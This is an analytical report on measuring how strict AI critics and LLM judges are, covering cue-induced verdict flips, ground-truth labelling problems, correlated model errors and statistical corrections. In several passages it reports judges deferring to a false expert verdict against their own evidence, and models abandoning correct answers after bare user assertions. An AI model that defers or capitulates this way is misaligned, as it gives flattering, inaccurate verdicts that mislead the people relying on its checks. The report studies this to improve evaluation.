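| Judge | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue |
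|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the cue and the least accurate with it. Sonnet had produced the work in two of the datasets, which might have made it less likely to change its verdicts there. But it had a lower harmful flip rate than Opus on the other three datasets too.

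False reports of failure generally did more damage than false reports of success. These are the harmful flip rates for each kind of cue:

| Dataset | Cue of failure | Cue of success |
|---|---|---|
| AJ-Bench Postgres (databases) | 61% | 34% |
| AJ-Bench Filesystem (organising files) | 50% | 18% |
| AJ-Bench Deep Search (web research) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28% | 5% |
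| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 21% | 36% |

On four of the five datasets, the judges were easier to make too strict than too lenient. Brown and colleagues suggest two reasons why SWE-Bench Verified was the exception. The models may have seen its problems in training, and the records often included tests that the agent had run and passed. Passing tests make a false report of failure harder to believe, and they might also make a false report of success easier to believe, since an agent's own tests can pass when its fix is wrong.

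The cue always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it lowered the threshold for failing work the judge had passed and raised it for work the judge had failed. These opposite shifts reduce accuracy even if the judge detects exactly the same faults as before, so the fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the judges became worse at reading evidence.

To find out what had changed, the researchers had three language models compare the judges' investigations with and without the cue. The models attributed 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful flips to "over-trust", meaning the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, then failed the work because the expert had failed it. One of the three models was Opus 4.7, which also broke ties, so these percentages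 depend partly on one judge's view of its own mistakes.

In other cases, the cue changed how the judge investigated. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 employees instead. Without a cue, the judge counted the real records and rated the work 25% complete. When given a false report of success, it stopped before counting them and gave 95%. A cue can also prompt a better search. After a true report of failure, one judge found an archived web page that disproved an agent's claim, which it hadn't looked for before. About a third of helpful flips involved a new check of this kind.

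### Which opinions have the most effect

In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues tested how the wording of the cue affected Sonnet 4.6. The judge marked which of seven or nine listed kinds of error appeared in a failed piece of work. The researchers then added a note about the errors and measured the share of previously unmarked kinds that the judge now marked as present.

When the note presented the errors as found by a domain expert, the share was 80%, compared with 54% for an automated checker and 38% for another language model. A note that the work "definitely" contained the errors had nearly three times the effect of a note that it "possibly" contained them. Notes with only a request to verify errors flagged by an expert still led the judge to mark 22–24% of the remaining kinds of error. Because all the work had failed, some of these errors may have been real, so the experiment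 measures strictness rather than skill.

These results suggest that when a second critic sees the first critic's verdict, its agreement may partly reflect that verdict, even if both critics have access to the evidence. It is safer to collect the second critic's verdict before showing it the first critic's.

Even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work produced an average harmful flip rate of 11%, compared with 31% for the confident expert. Some of these flips may be ordinary variation between runs, because a judge that accepts a piece of work 80% of the time has about a 10% chance of rejecting it in at least two of three runs, even with no cue.

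Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models that choose the better of two answers. To correct for verdicts that change even when the prompt doesn't, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed. A claim that most people preferred the worse answer had little effect on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, or adding a fake citation to it, still changed many verdicts. Newer models may be harder to sway with other people's opinions, or a crowd's supposed preferences may influence models less than an expert's finding.

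Warning the judge reduces harmful flips, but it also reduces helpful ones. Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Its harmful flip rate fell from 18% to 5%, and its helpful flip rate fell from 30% to 12%. These harmful flip rates are averaged differently from the 11% above. The warning may work less well in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of cue the judge would face.

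### When the author replies

Some checking systems let the model that made a claim answer an objection. If the critic concedes too easily, it will be more lenient at the end of the exchange than at the start.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then presented each with a conflicting answer from another model. Sometimes the conflicting answer and its reasoning came as a follow-up message from a user. At other times, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick one. On average, the models adopted the other answer 56% of the time in conversation and 44% of the time side by side. Every model except GPT-4o mini adopted it more often in conversation.

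The models switched most often, 84.5% of the time, when the user gave no reasoning and just wrote that the answer should be, say, C. They gave up 93% of their wrong answers, but also 76% of their right ones. In the side-by-side comparison, they gave up 56% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones.

Kim and Khashabi subtract the percentage of right answers that models gave up from the percentage of wrong answers they gave up, and call the result the correction rate. It was 25 points in the side-by-side format and 17 after the bare assertion, so they recommend the side-by-side format. The correction rate is Youden's J applied to giving up answers instead of disputing claims, and an extreme threshold can lower J even when a model is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Based on the average rates, d′ was about 0.6 side by side and 0.8 after the assertion. The models were therefore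 not clearly worse at telling right from wrong after the assertion, but they gave up answers much more readily. Models differed, though, and Llama 3.3 70B gave up nearly 98% of its answers after the assertion, whether they were right or wrong.

These models were defending their own answers rather than their objections to someone else's, and they date from 2024 and 2025, so today's critics may behave differently. The effect could still be large. When the user's message included full reasoning, the models gave up 45% of right answers and 66% of wrong ones. Suppose the critic from the canal example, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, withdrew 45% of its valid disputes and 66% of its mistaken ones. Its false-alarm rate would fall to 3% and its precision would rise from 75% to 83%, but its hit rate would fall to 33%, so it would miss two thirds of the errors.

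One remedy is to show a fresh critic the objection and the reply side by side. Evaluators should also record verdicts before and after the reply, since the critic could look much stricter in one set than in the other.

### What training rewards

In theory, the way developers reward a critic during training determines where its threshold ends up. Suppose a critic earns r points for disputing a wrong claim and loses k points for disputing a correct one, and acceptances earn nothing. If the probability that a claim is wrong is p, a dispute earns pr − (1 − p)k points on average. Disputing therefore pays whenever

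p > k / (r + k)

If the reward for a hit (r) equals the penalty for a false alarm (k), the critic should dispute claims that are more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is four times the reward, it should dispute only claims that are more than 80% likely to be wrong. If there is no penalty, it should dispute every claim that has any chance of being wrong.

Critics A and B, which had equal skill, checked 1,000 claims, of which 200 were wrong. With one point per hit and no penalty for false alarms, A would score 180 and B 140, but a critic that disputed every claim would score 200. With a half-point penalty for each false alarm, A would score 60, B would score 100, and the critic that disputed every claim would score -200. Developers can also reward a critic for making valid objections, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs.

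Rewarding a critic when users agree with it should make it less strict, because people often don't notice errors in answers they already believe. Suppose users always agree when the critic accepts a correct claim, and agree 60% of the time when it accepts a wrong one. They agree with 80% of its valid disputes and none of its mistaken ones. If the critic earns a point each time the user agrees, and p is the probability that the claim is wrong, disputing earns more on average only when 0.8p > 0.6p + (1 − p), or when p is above about 83%. If users always recognised the truth, the cutoff would be 50%.

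This reasoning assumes that the critic learns exactly what the reward favours. The measurements from Wu and colleagues show what happened to two models after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. LLaVA-Critic-R1 is a critic that its developers trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The MiMo results are for the model with its reasoning switched off. All the rates are for edited charts, with d′ and c calculated from them:

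| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B before reinforcement learning | 74% | 40% | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B after | 55% | 21% | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59% | 44% | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 33% | 23% | 0.3 | +0.6 |

Both models became more lenient, and neither became noticeably better at telling flawed edits from good ones. LLaVA-Critic-R1 may have become less skilled on copied charts, where its hit rate was 9%, compared with 33% for Qwen, and both rarely rejected a faithful copy. The comparisons don't isolate the reward from the rest of the training, so we can't tell from them whether any particular reward, such as one for agreement, made the models more lenient.

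### Reporting strictness so that others can repeat it

Since all of these conditions can change a critic's verdicts, a measurement of strictness is repeatable only if the report describes them:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | Switching off MiMo's reasoning raised its false-alarm rate on copied charts from 21% to 96%. |
| Full prompt, including examples and other people's verdicts | One added sentence reversed 38% of Opus 4.7's correct verdicts. |
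| Evidence supplied, including tools and the author's replies | Removing the agent's own account changed many verdicts on computer-use tasks. |
| Verdict scale, and which verdicts count as disputes | Gemini and Sonar swapped places as the strictest and most lenient fact-checkers when the cutoff moved. |
| Error rate of the claims | The same critic disputes more claims when more of them are wrong. |

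A model's everyday name may not identify the exact version tested. Brown and colleagues call one of their judges Opus 4.7 in most places and Opus 4.6 in others, which leaves some doubt about which version produced the over-trust results. Wu and colleagues give dated identifiers for the commercial models they tested. Their result for GPT-5.2 could be reported as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, published chart-editing prompt with no examples, original and edited charts supplied, accept or reject, 51% of edits flawed, hit rate 69.6%, false-alarm rate 9.3%."

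## Ground truth, and why agreement between critics cannot replace it

Calculating a critic's hit rate or false-alarm rate requires knowing which claims are wrong. The labels that mark each claim as right or wrong are called the ground truth, and they usually come from one of four sources.

| Source of labels | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and formal proofs | Whether a program gives the expected output, or a proof follows from its assumptions | Whether the tests cover everything that matters, or the formal statement matches the original question |
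| Errors planted in correct work | Whether a critic notices a known fault, and whether it objects to the same work without the fault | How well it catches the errors that models make on their own |
| Expert annotation | Where a piece of work goes wrong, and why | Errors that the experts overlooked |
| Majority of models | Which verdicts are unusual | Whether the usual verdict is right |

A majority vote among models is the easiest of these to obtain, so people may settle for it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used one for most of their 600 exam answers.

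### Proofs and tests

Checking a long mathematical proof by hand is a lot of work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software can check every step automatically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses Lean for a set of 68 mathematical problems.

A proof that Lean accepts is sound, but it proves the formal statement it was given, which may not be the one the writer meant. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "above 2" when formalising it, a model could refute the formal version in one line, because 2 isn't the sum of two primes, and Lean would accept the refutation. Fifty of Epoch AI's formal statements came from a Google project, and AI wrote the other 18, which passed an initial review. Epoch AI warned that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

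Tests for code have the same weakness. A program passes if it gives the right output in the cases someone thought to try. If a critic finds a real bug outside those cases, its objection will count as a false alarm because the program is labeled correct.

### Planted errors and clean controls

Researchers can also put an error into correct work, so that they know exactly what the critic should find. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) does this with requests to assistants that recommend films, books, news, products and local businesses. In one example, a user asks for a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. A careless assistant recommends a book anyway and makes up its type size. The request contains no warning to look for a problem.

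GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests. The writing model started with a request the assistant could answer from the available data, then added one fault and changed as little else as possible. Each model reviewed the other's requests. After review and deduplication, 4,623 of the original 6,250 requests remained.

Eleven models noticed the fault 51.5% of the time on average, ranging from 19% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they noticed it, they usually explained it well.

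These detection figures are hit rates, because they cover only the faulty requests. An assistant that objected to every request could score very well, so the clean versions are needed to catch this. Suppose two assistants each object to 60% of the faulty requests, but one objects to 5% of the clean ones and the other to 55%. Their hit rates are identical, but the first has a d′ of 1.9 and the second a d′ of only 0.1, which means the second can hardly tell faulty requests from clean ones.

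Each clean request also closely matches a faulty one. If the faulty requests were longer or odder than the clean ones, a critic could tell them apart by length or oddness without detecting the fault.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make naturally. In RPCBench, the reviewing model threw out requests in which the fault was unclear, probably including some whose fault was merely too subtle for it. The work labeled clean must also contain no errors, because a critic that finds one nobody planted is scored as raising a false alarm.

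Even with planted faults, the free-text replies still needed judges. Three language models decided whether each reply identified the fault. Two graduate students scored 500 of the replies and agreed with the models 82.6% of the time.

### Experts who mark the error

A label for a whole answer can credit a critic with catching an error it missed. Suppose a critic wrongly dates the Suez Canal's opening to 1896 and rejects the Suez Canal answer for giving a different year. The rejection counts as a hit because the answer does contain an error: it mentions locks that don't exist. If the labels marked each error, the critic would get a miss for the locks and a false alarm for the date.

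*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides labels of this kind for long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the artificial language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked the specific errors in its reasoning. Recchia and colleagues argue that most earlier research on overseeing AI focused on whether a judge reached the right verdict, and much less on whether it found the real problem. A judge that rejects bad answers for the wrong reasons may do much worse on harder questions.

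To produce some of the flawed solutions in FindTheFlaws, the researchers asked models to introduce errors, and people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote the results. FindTheFlaws concentrates on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, so a critic that does well on it might still miss smaller ones.

On some of the tasks, the experts did better than the best models, which makes it easier to justify using the experts as ground truth. But once a critic is about as good as the experts, a disagreement between them could be either side's mistake.

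### When the label is wrong

A critic that correctly judges a mislabelled claim is scored as wrong. If 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and labellers miss 40 of these and mark 40 correct claims as wrong, the labels are 92% accurate.

A perfect critic disputes all 200 wrong claims. The labels turn 40 of those disputes into false alarms. It also accepts the 40 correct claims that the labels wrongly condemn, and these count as misses. Now compare it with a critic that makes exactly the same mistakes as the people who did the labelling:

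| | Measured hit rate | Measured false-alarm rate | True hit rate | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect critic | 80% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Critic that repeats the labelling mistakes | 100% | 0% | 80% | 5% |

When some labels are wrong, a worse critic can easily outscore a better one. Wrong labels distort scores most when critics are good, because a good critic makes few false alarms and the labelling mistakes can outnumber them.

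Having an expert recheck every apparent false alarm helps, but it only corrects labels that wrongly lowered the critic's score. Where the critic and the label made the same mistake, the critic is still scored as correct, so the expert should also recheck a sample of the verdicts that match the labels.

### The errors in FrontierMath

Even careful experts can get labels wrong. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems on which Epoch AI tests models. Mathematicians wrote the problems and the reference answers, and a program compares each model's answer with the reference. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but a second review of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in 20.

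The true figure turned out to be far higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but said it would finish a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Of the 350 problems, Epoch AI had corrected 135 and removed 12.

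The problem set had grown and changed since 2024, so the two rates aren't for exactly the same problems. But the jump from 5% to 42% suggests that the second reviewers missed a great deal. These problems can take a specialist days to solve, and checking an answer properly may take nearly as long.

Before the correction, a critic that disputed one of the wrong reference answers would have had its objection counted as a false alarm. It isn't clear how many of the AI-assisted flags the human review confirmed, so the case doesn't give a precision or a hit rate. It does show critics finding errors that human reviewers had missed. The corrected set may still contain errors that AI tends to miss, since an AI-assisted review is least likely to flag a problem when the models make the same mistake as the problem's author.

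### Labels that go out of date

A label can be correct when it is written and wrong a week later. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as the UK's prime minister in July 2026, the claim that Starmer is prime minister became false, and any label marking it true became wrong.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how leading chatbots cope with this sort of change. They asked the chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. The chatbots were often accurate but sometimes presented outdated information as current.

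TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article from the Turkish public broadcaster, describes some of the failures. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Starmer as prime minister. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, some chatbots answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

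A critic's test set needs a date on each claim and on each label. Whether "The prime minister is Keir Starmer" is true can change, so the claim should be written as "Keir Starmer was prime minister on 1 June 2026". If an evaluator reuses June's labels in September, a critic with a search tool will seem to have got worse, because it will dispute claims that have since become false but are still labelled correct. A critic with no search tool might score perfectly because its knowledge is as out of date as the labels.

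Since the answers to the football question changed from one day to the next, evaluators should also repeat a critic's test over several days.

Publishing the right answer doesn't ensure that models will use it. Full Fact (2026) also asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its articles about them.

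A claim with a precise date can still be hard to check. On 4 August, Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 for small-boat arrivals in the UK in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, which was 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. A critic that only rechecked the arithmetic would accept it.

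### What a disagreement proves

When labels are missing or doubtful, it would be useful to learn something from the critics' verdicts alone. A disagreement does seem to prove that somebody is wrong. The argument goes like this:

1. The claim is either wrong or correct.
2. One critic disputes the claim and another accepts it.
3. Both critics are judging the same claim by the same standard.
4. Therefore, one of the critics is mistaken.

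The conclusion follows from the premises. Anyone can confirm premise 2 by reading the verdicts, so only premises 1 and 3 can fail.

Vague categories are the main threat to premise 1. There may be no fact about whether a claim with one small omission is "Mostly True" or "Mixed", so two critics could choose different labels without either making a mistake. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. The claim "You need photo ID to vote in the UK" is true of general elections in Great Britain but false of elections to the Scottish Parliament. One critic could accept it as a fair summary, and another could dispute it because it leaves out the exceptions. Full Fact found that several chatbots answered questions like this with one answer for the whole UK, even though the rules differ between its nations.

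Rewriting the claim usually solves this. "You need photo ID to vote in a Scottish Parliament election" is false, so a critic that accepts it has made a mistake. Disagreements between "True" and "False" are also harder to blame on vagueness than disagreements between neighbouring labels, though the Lenz claim that slavery is illegal everywhere did produce one.

Premise 3 fails when the critics have different evidence or instructions. If one critic's source confirms the claim and the other's doesn't mention it, "supported" and "not enough evidence" may both be correct, given what each critic read. The critics may also have checked the claim on different days.

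If all the premises hold, disagreements set a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose two critics give opposite verdicts on 20% of claims. For each of those claims, one critic is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one critic is wrong about 10% or more of all the claims. The disagreements don't identify the worse critic. They also don't set a maximum, because both critics could be wrong about any number of the claims on which they agree.

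### When critics agree on a mistake

Agreement between critics is good evidence that they are right if they make their mistakes independently. For example, two such critics that are each right 80% of the time will give the same yes-or-no verdict on 68% of claims, and that shared verdict will be right 94% of the time.

But suppose the two critics make their mistakes on exactly the same claims. They then agree about everything, but their shared verdict is right only 80% of the time. That is no better than asking one critic, so this pair is less informative than the pair that agrees less often.

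Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

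Some of this agreement comes from shared origins. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. But a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate of agreement on mistakes by about 2 points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. On the larger leaderboard, the two effects were closer, at roughly 7 and 5 points. So two highly accurate critics from different companies may be less independent than they look. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel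 and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, using a measure that also accounted for the probabilities models gave to each option.

Wrong labels could explain part of this pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to choose the true answer and be marked as making the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions on a benchmark of more than 12,000. If they had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would typically have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%. When all 37 models choose the same answer over the official one, it seems worth having a person check the official answer.

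Where the labels are sound, though, a majority vote among models is a poor substitute for them, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. By comparison, a majority vote among 15 independent voters, each right only 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, would be right 98% of the time.

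The best model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than that majority, so on at least 6.2% of the questions it must have been right where the majority was wrong. If the majority's answers were used as ground truth, every one of those correct answers would count as a mistake.

The same thing happens when a single strong model supplies the labels. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models by whether they agree with it. When the judge and another model are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time:

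| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right | 55 | 77 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong in the same way as the judge | 9 | 4 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 81 |

The weaker model gains four points because it shares the judge's mistakes, while the stronger one loses nine because the judge can't recognise most of the correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on real leaderboards, where judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

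### How much a jury adds

The usual argument for asking several critics goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. He showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable with more voters, as long as each voter is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently.

Yang and colleagues worked out what happens when the votes aren't independent. They let q, the chance that a vote is correct, vary from question to question. The values of q follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1:

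q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

p is the accuracy of a single vote, and ρ measures how strongly the votes tend to be right or wrong together. When ρ is close to 0, q is about the same for every question and the votes are nearly independent. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so on any given question the jurors are usually all right or all wrong.

The chance that at least two of three voters are right is 3q² − 2q³. Averaging this over all questions gives the jury's accuracy. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, then q² averages 0.72 and q³ averages 0.672, so the jury is right 3 × 0.72 − 2 × 0.672 = 81.6% of the time. The same calculation for other values gives:

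| Error correlation (ρ) | One voter | Three voters | Five voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.25 | 80.0% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.50 | 80.0% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.70 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Most of the benefit is gone by the time ρ reaches 0.5. Yang and colleagues measured higher values when they asked one judge the same question several times and counted the answers as votes. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

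The formula that assumes independence was typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points on the two datasets tested, and the corrected formula was off by less than one. That is a very good fit, but ρ was estimated from the same votes, so it is less impressive than predicting the accuracy of a new jury would be.

Running the same judge several times is the least promising way to form a jury. Juries of different judges also did worse than they would have with independent errors, so mixing model families doesn't make their errors independent, at least when every judge gets the same prompt.

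Letting the judges debate didn't clearly help either. When Qwen3-4B debated GLM-5.1, the accuracy of the pair's decision rose by 24 points between the first round and the last, to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone was right 90.0% of the time. The weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Even that is uncertain, because the program substituted a default verdict whenever it couldn't parse a judge's answer, and it kept no record of how often this happened.

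### The case for a panel

Panels of critics can still be worth using, as GitHub's test of mixed-family code reviewers showed. They also reduce the influence of any one critic's self-preference or quirks.

How much a panel helps depends heavily on how it uses the votes. Take four critics like the one in the canal example. The last two columns apply the formula from Yang and colleagues separately to the wrong claims and the correct ones, with a ρ of 0.5:

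| Rule for a dispute | Hit rate, independent | False alarms, independent | Hit rate, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| At least two of four dispute | 82% | 5% | 68% | 11% |
| At least one of four disputes | 97% | 34% | 81% | 19% |

When critics' votes are correlated, requiring two of them to dispute a claim is only slightly better than using one critic. If any single dispute sends a claim to a person, the panel catches 81% of the errors instead of 60%, and the person has to check about twice as many correct claims. The extra checking could be well worthwhile when a missed error has serious consequences. The panel finds the claims that need checking, and someone who can look at the evidence makes the decision.

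The results on Colombian law also favour this use. A majority vote discarded correct answers that at least one model had given. A lawyer who saw the disagreement could have recovered some of them, although the votes would not show which model to believe.

Anyone building a panel should choose critics that share few errors. If two critics each miss 40% of wrong claims and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 16%. If both actually miss the same 30%, the correlation between their misses is (0.30 − 0.16) / (0.40 × 0.60), or about 0.6, and the second critic adds little. If both miss only the same 18%, the second critic is valuable even if it isn't very accurate. This calculation requires ground truth, in the form of a sample of claims known to be wrong. Agreement rates can't replace that sample, because two critics that always agree might both be excellent or might both be making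 the same mistakes.

### Checks that need no model

Ordinary software can settle some questions without a critic. It can check whether a cited paper exists, whether a web link works, whether a quotation appears in its supposed source, and whether a date falls within the period a claim describes. There is little reason to have several language models vote on such questions, because software gives the same answer every time, and when it makes a mistake, a programmer can find the rule responsible.

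Failing one of these checks is often a strong reason to reject a citation, but passing it only rules out a particular kind of fault. Suppose the Suez Canal answer cites an encyclopedia article for its claim about the locks. Software can confirm that the article exists and contains the word "locks", but the article might say that the canal has no locks.

Grading without a language model still requires good labels. The program that graded answers to FrontierMath checked whether they exactly matched the reference answers, so where a reference answer was wrong, it consistently marked correct answers as incorrect.

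It makes sense to let software handle the questions that have exact answers and leave the rest to the critic, such as whether a passage supports the claim that cites it. That task is narrower than "check this answer" and easier for experts to label.

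## Calibrating a critic

"Calibrating" a critic can mean three things. An evaluator can correct the critic's dispute rate to estimate the share of claims that are actually wrong. A developer can set the critic's threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Either can also check whether judgments the critic makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. All three depend on having claims already known to be true or false.

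### Correcting a dispute rate

An evaluator who knows a critic's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F can work backwards from its dispute rate D to the error rate e. The formula for the dispute rate was D = F + e(H − F). Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by H − F gives

e = (D − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a critic disputes 70% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. If it disputes 28% of a batch of claims, the batch's error rate is (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 30%. If it disputes 16% of the next batch, that batch's error rate is 10%. The error rate fell by 20 percentage points, but the dispute rate fell by only 12.

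This critic's raw dispute rate matches the share of claims that are wrong only when that share is 25%, because its misses and false alarms then cancel out. Below 25%, false alarms outnumber misses and the dispute rate is too high; above 25%, it is too low.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues count acceptances instead of disputes, so their formula looks different:

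share correct = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the judge accepts (1 − D in this report's terms), q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects (H), and q₁ is the share of correct answers it accepts (1 − F). Substituting these gives (H − D) / (H − F), and subtracting that from 1 gives (D − F) / (H − F).

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same 70% and 10% rates, using 1,000 new answers and 200 labelled ones. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few levels where the raw rate was about right. The interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

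### How many labelled claims it takes

Evaluators have to estimate H and F from a limited number of labelled claims, which makes the corrected rate uncertain. If they check n new claims, and have w labelled claims that are wrong and r that are correct, the standard error of e is approximately

√[D(1 − D)/n + e²H(1 − H)/w + (1 − e)²F(1 − F)/r] / (H − F)

The three terms under the root come from the uncertainty in D, H and F. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, though Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples. Running the critic on more claims is easy and shrinks the first term almost to zero, but only more labels can shrink the other two.

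These are the margins for the critic above when it has checked a very large number of new claims:

| Labelled claims, half of them wrong | Margin if 30% of new claims are wrong | Margin if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11.6 points | ±12.7 points |
| 200 | ±8.2 points | ±8.9 points |
| 500 | ±5.2 points | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.7 points | ±4.0 points |

With 200 labels split evenly between wrong and correct claims, an estimate of 10% has a margin of error of 8.9 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Labeling more correct claims than wrong ones would narrow the margin, because most of the new claims are correct and the false-alarm rate therefore matters more. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels, which here suggests about 150 correct claims and 50 wrong ones and reduces the margin to 7.5 points.

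It may be better to have people label 200 of the new claims, chosen at random, and count the wrong ones without using the critic. The margin of error would be 4.2 points at an error rate of 10% and 6.4 points at 30%, both narrower than the margins obtained using the critic with the same number of labels.

Lee and colleagues calculated that a critic that is equally accurate on wrong and correct claims needs an accuracy of at least 85% to have any chance of doing better. At 90%, it does better if between 17% and 83% of the claims are wrong. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction is most useful when the labels already exist and the evaluator can reuse them for many new batches.

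### When the correction fails

The correction divides by H − F, so it becomes unstable when a critic can hardly tell wrong claims from correct ones. If H is 30% and F is 25%, a dispute rate of 26% implies that 20% of claims are wrong, and a rate of 27% implies 40%. If H equals F, the formula divides by zero, and the dispute rate contains no information about the error rate.

This happens with real judges. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an H − F of just 0.05 for judging whether code was correct, compared with 0.41 for choosing between chatbot answers.

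A critic that disputes almost nothing causes similar trouble. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents handling transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true share of defective cases could be 56%, assuming a hit rate of 18% and no false alarms, or 29%, assuming a hit rate of 22% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true share from that result.

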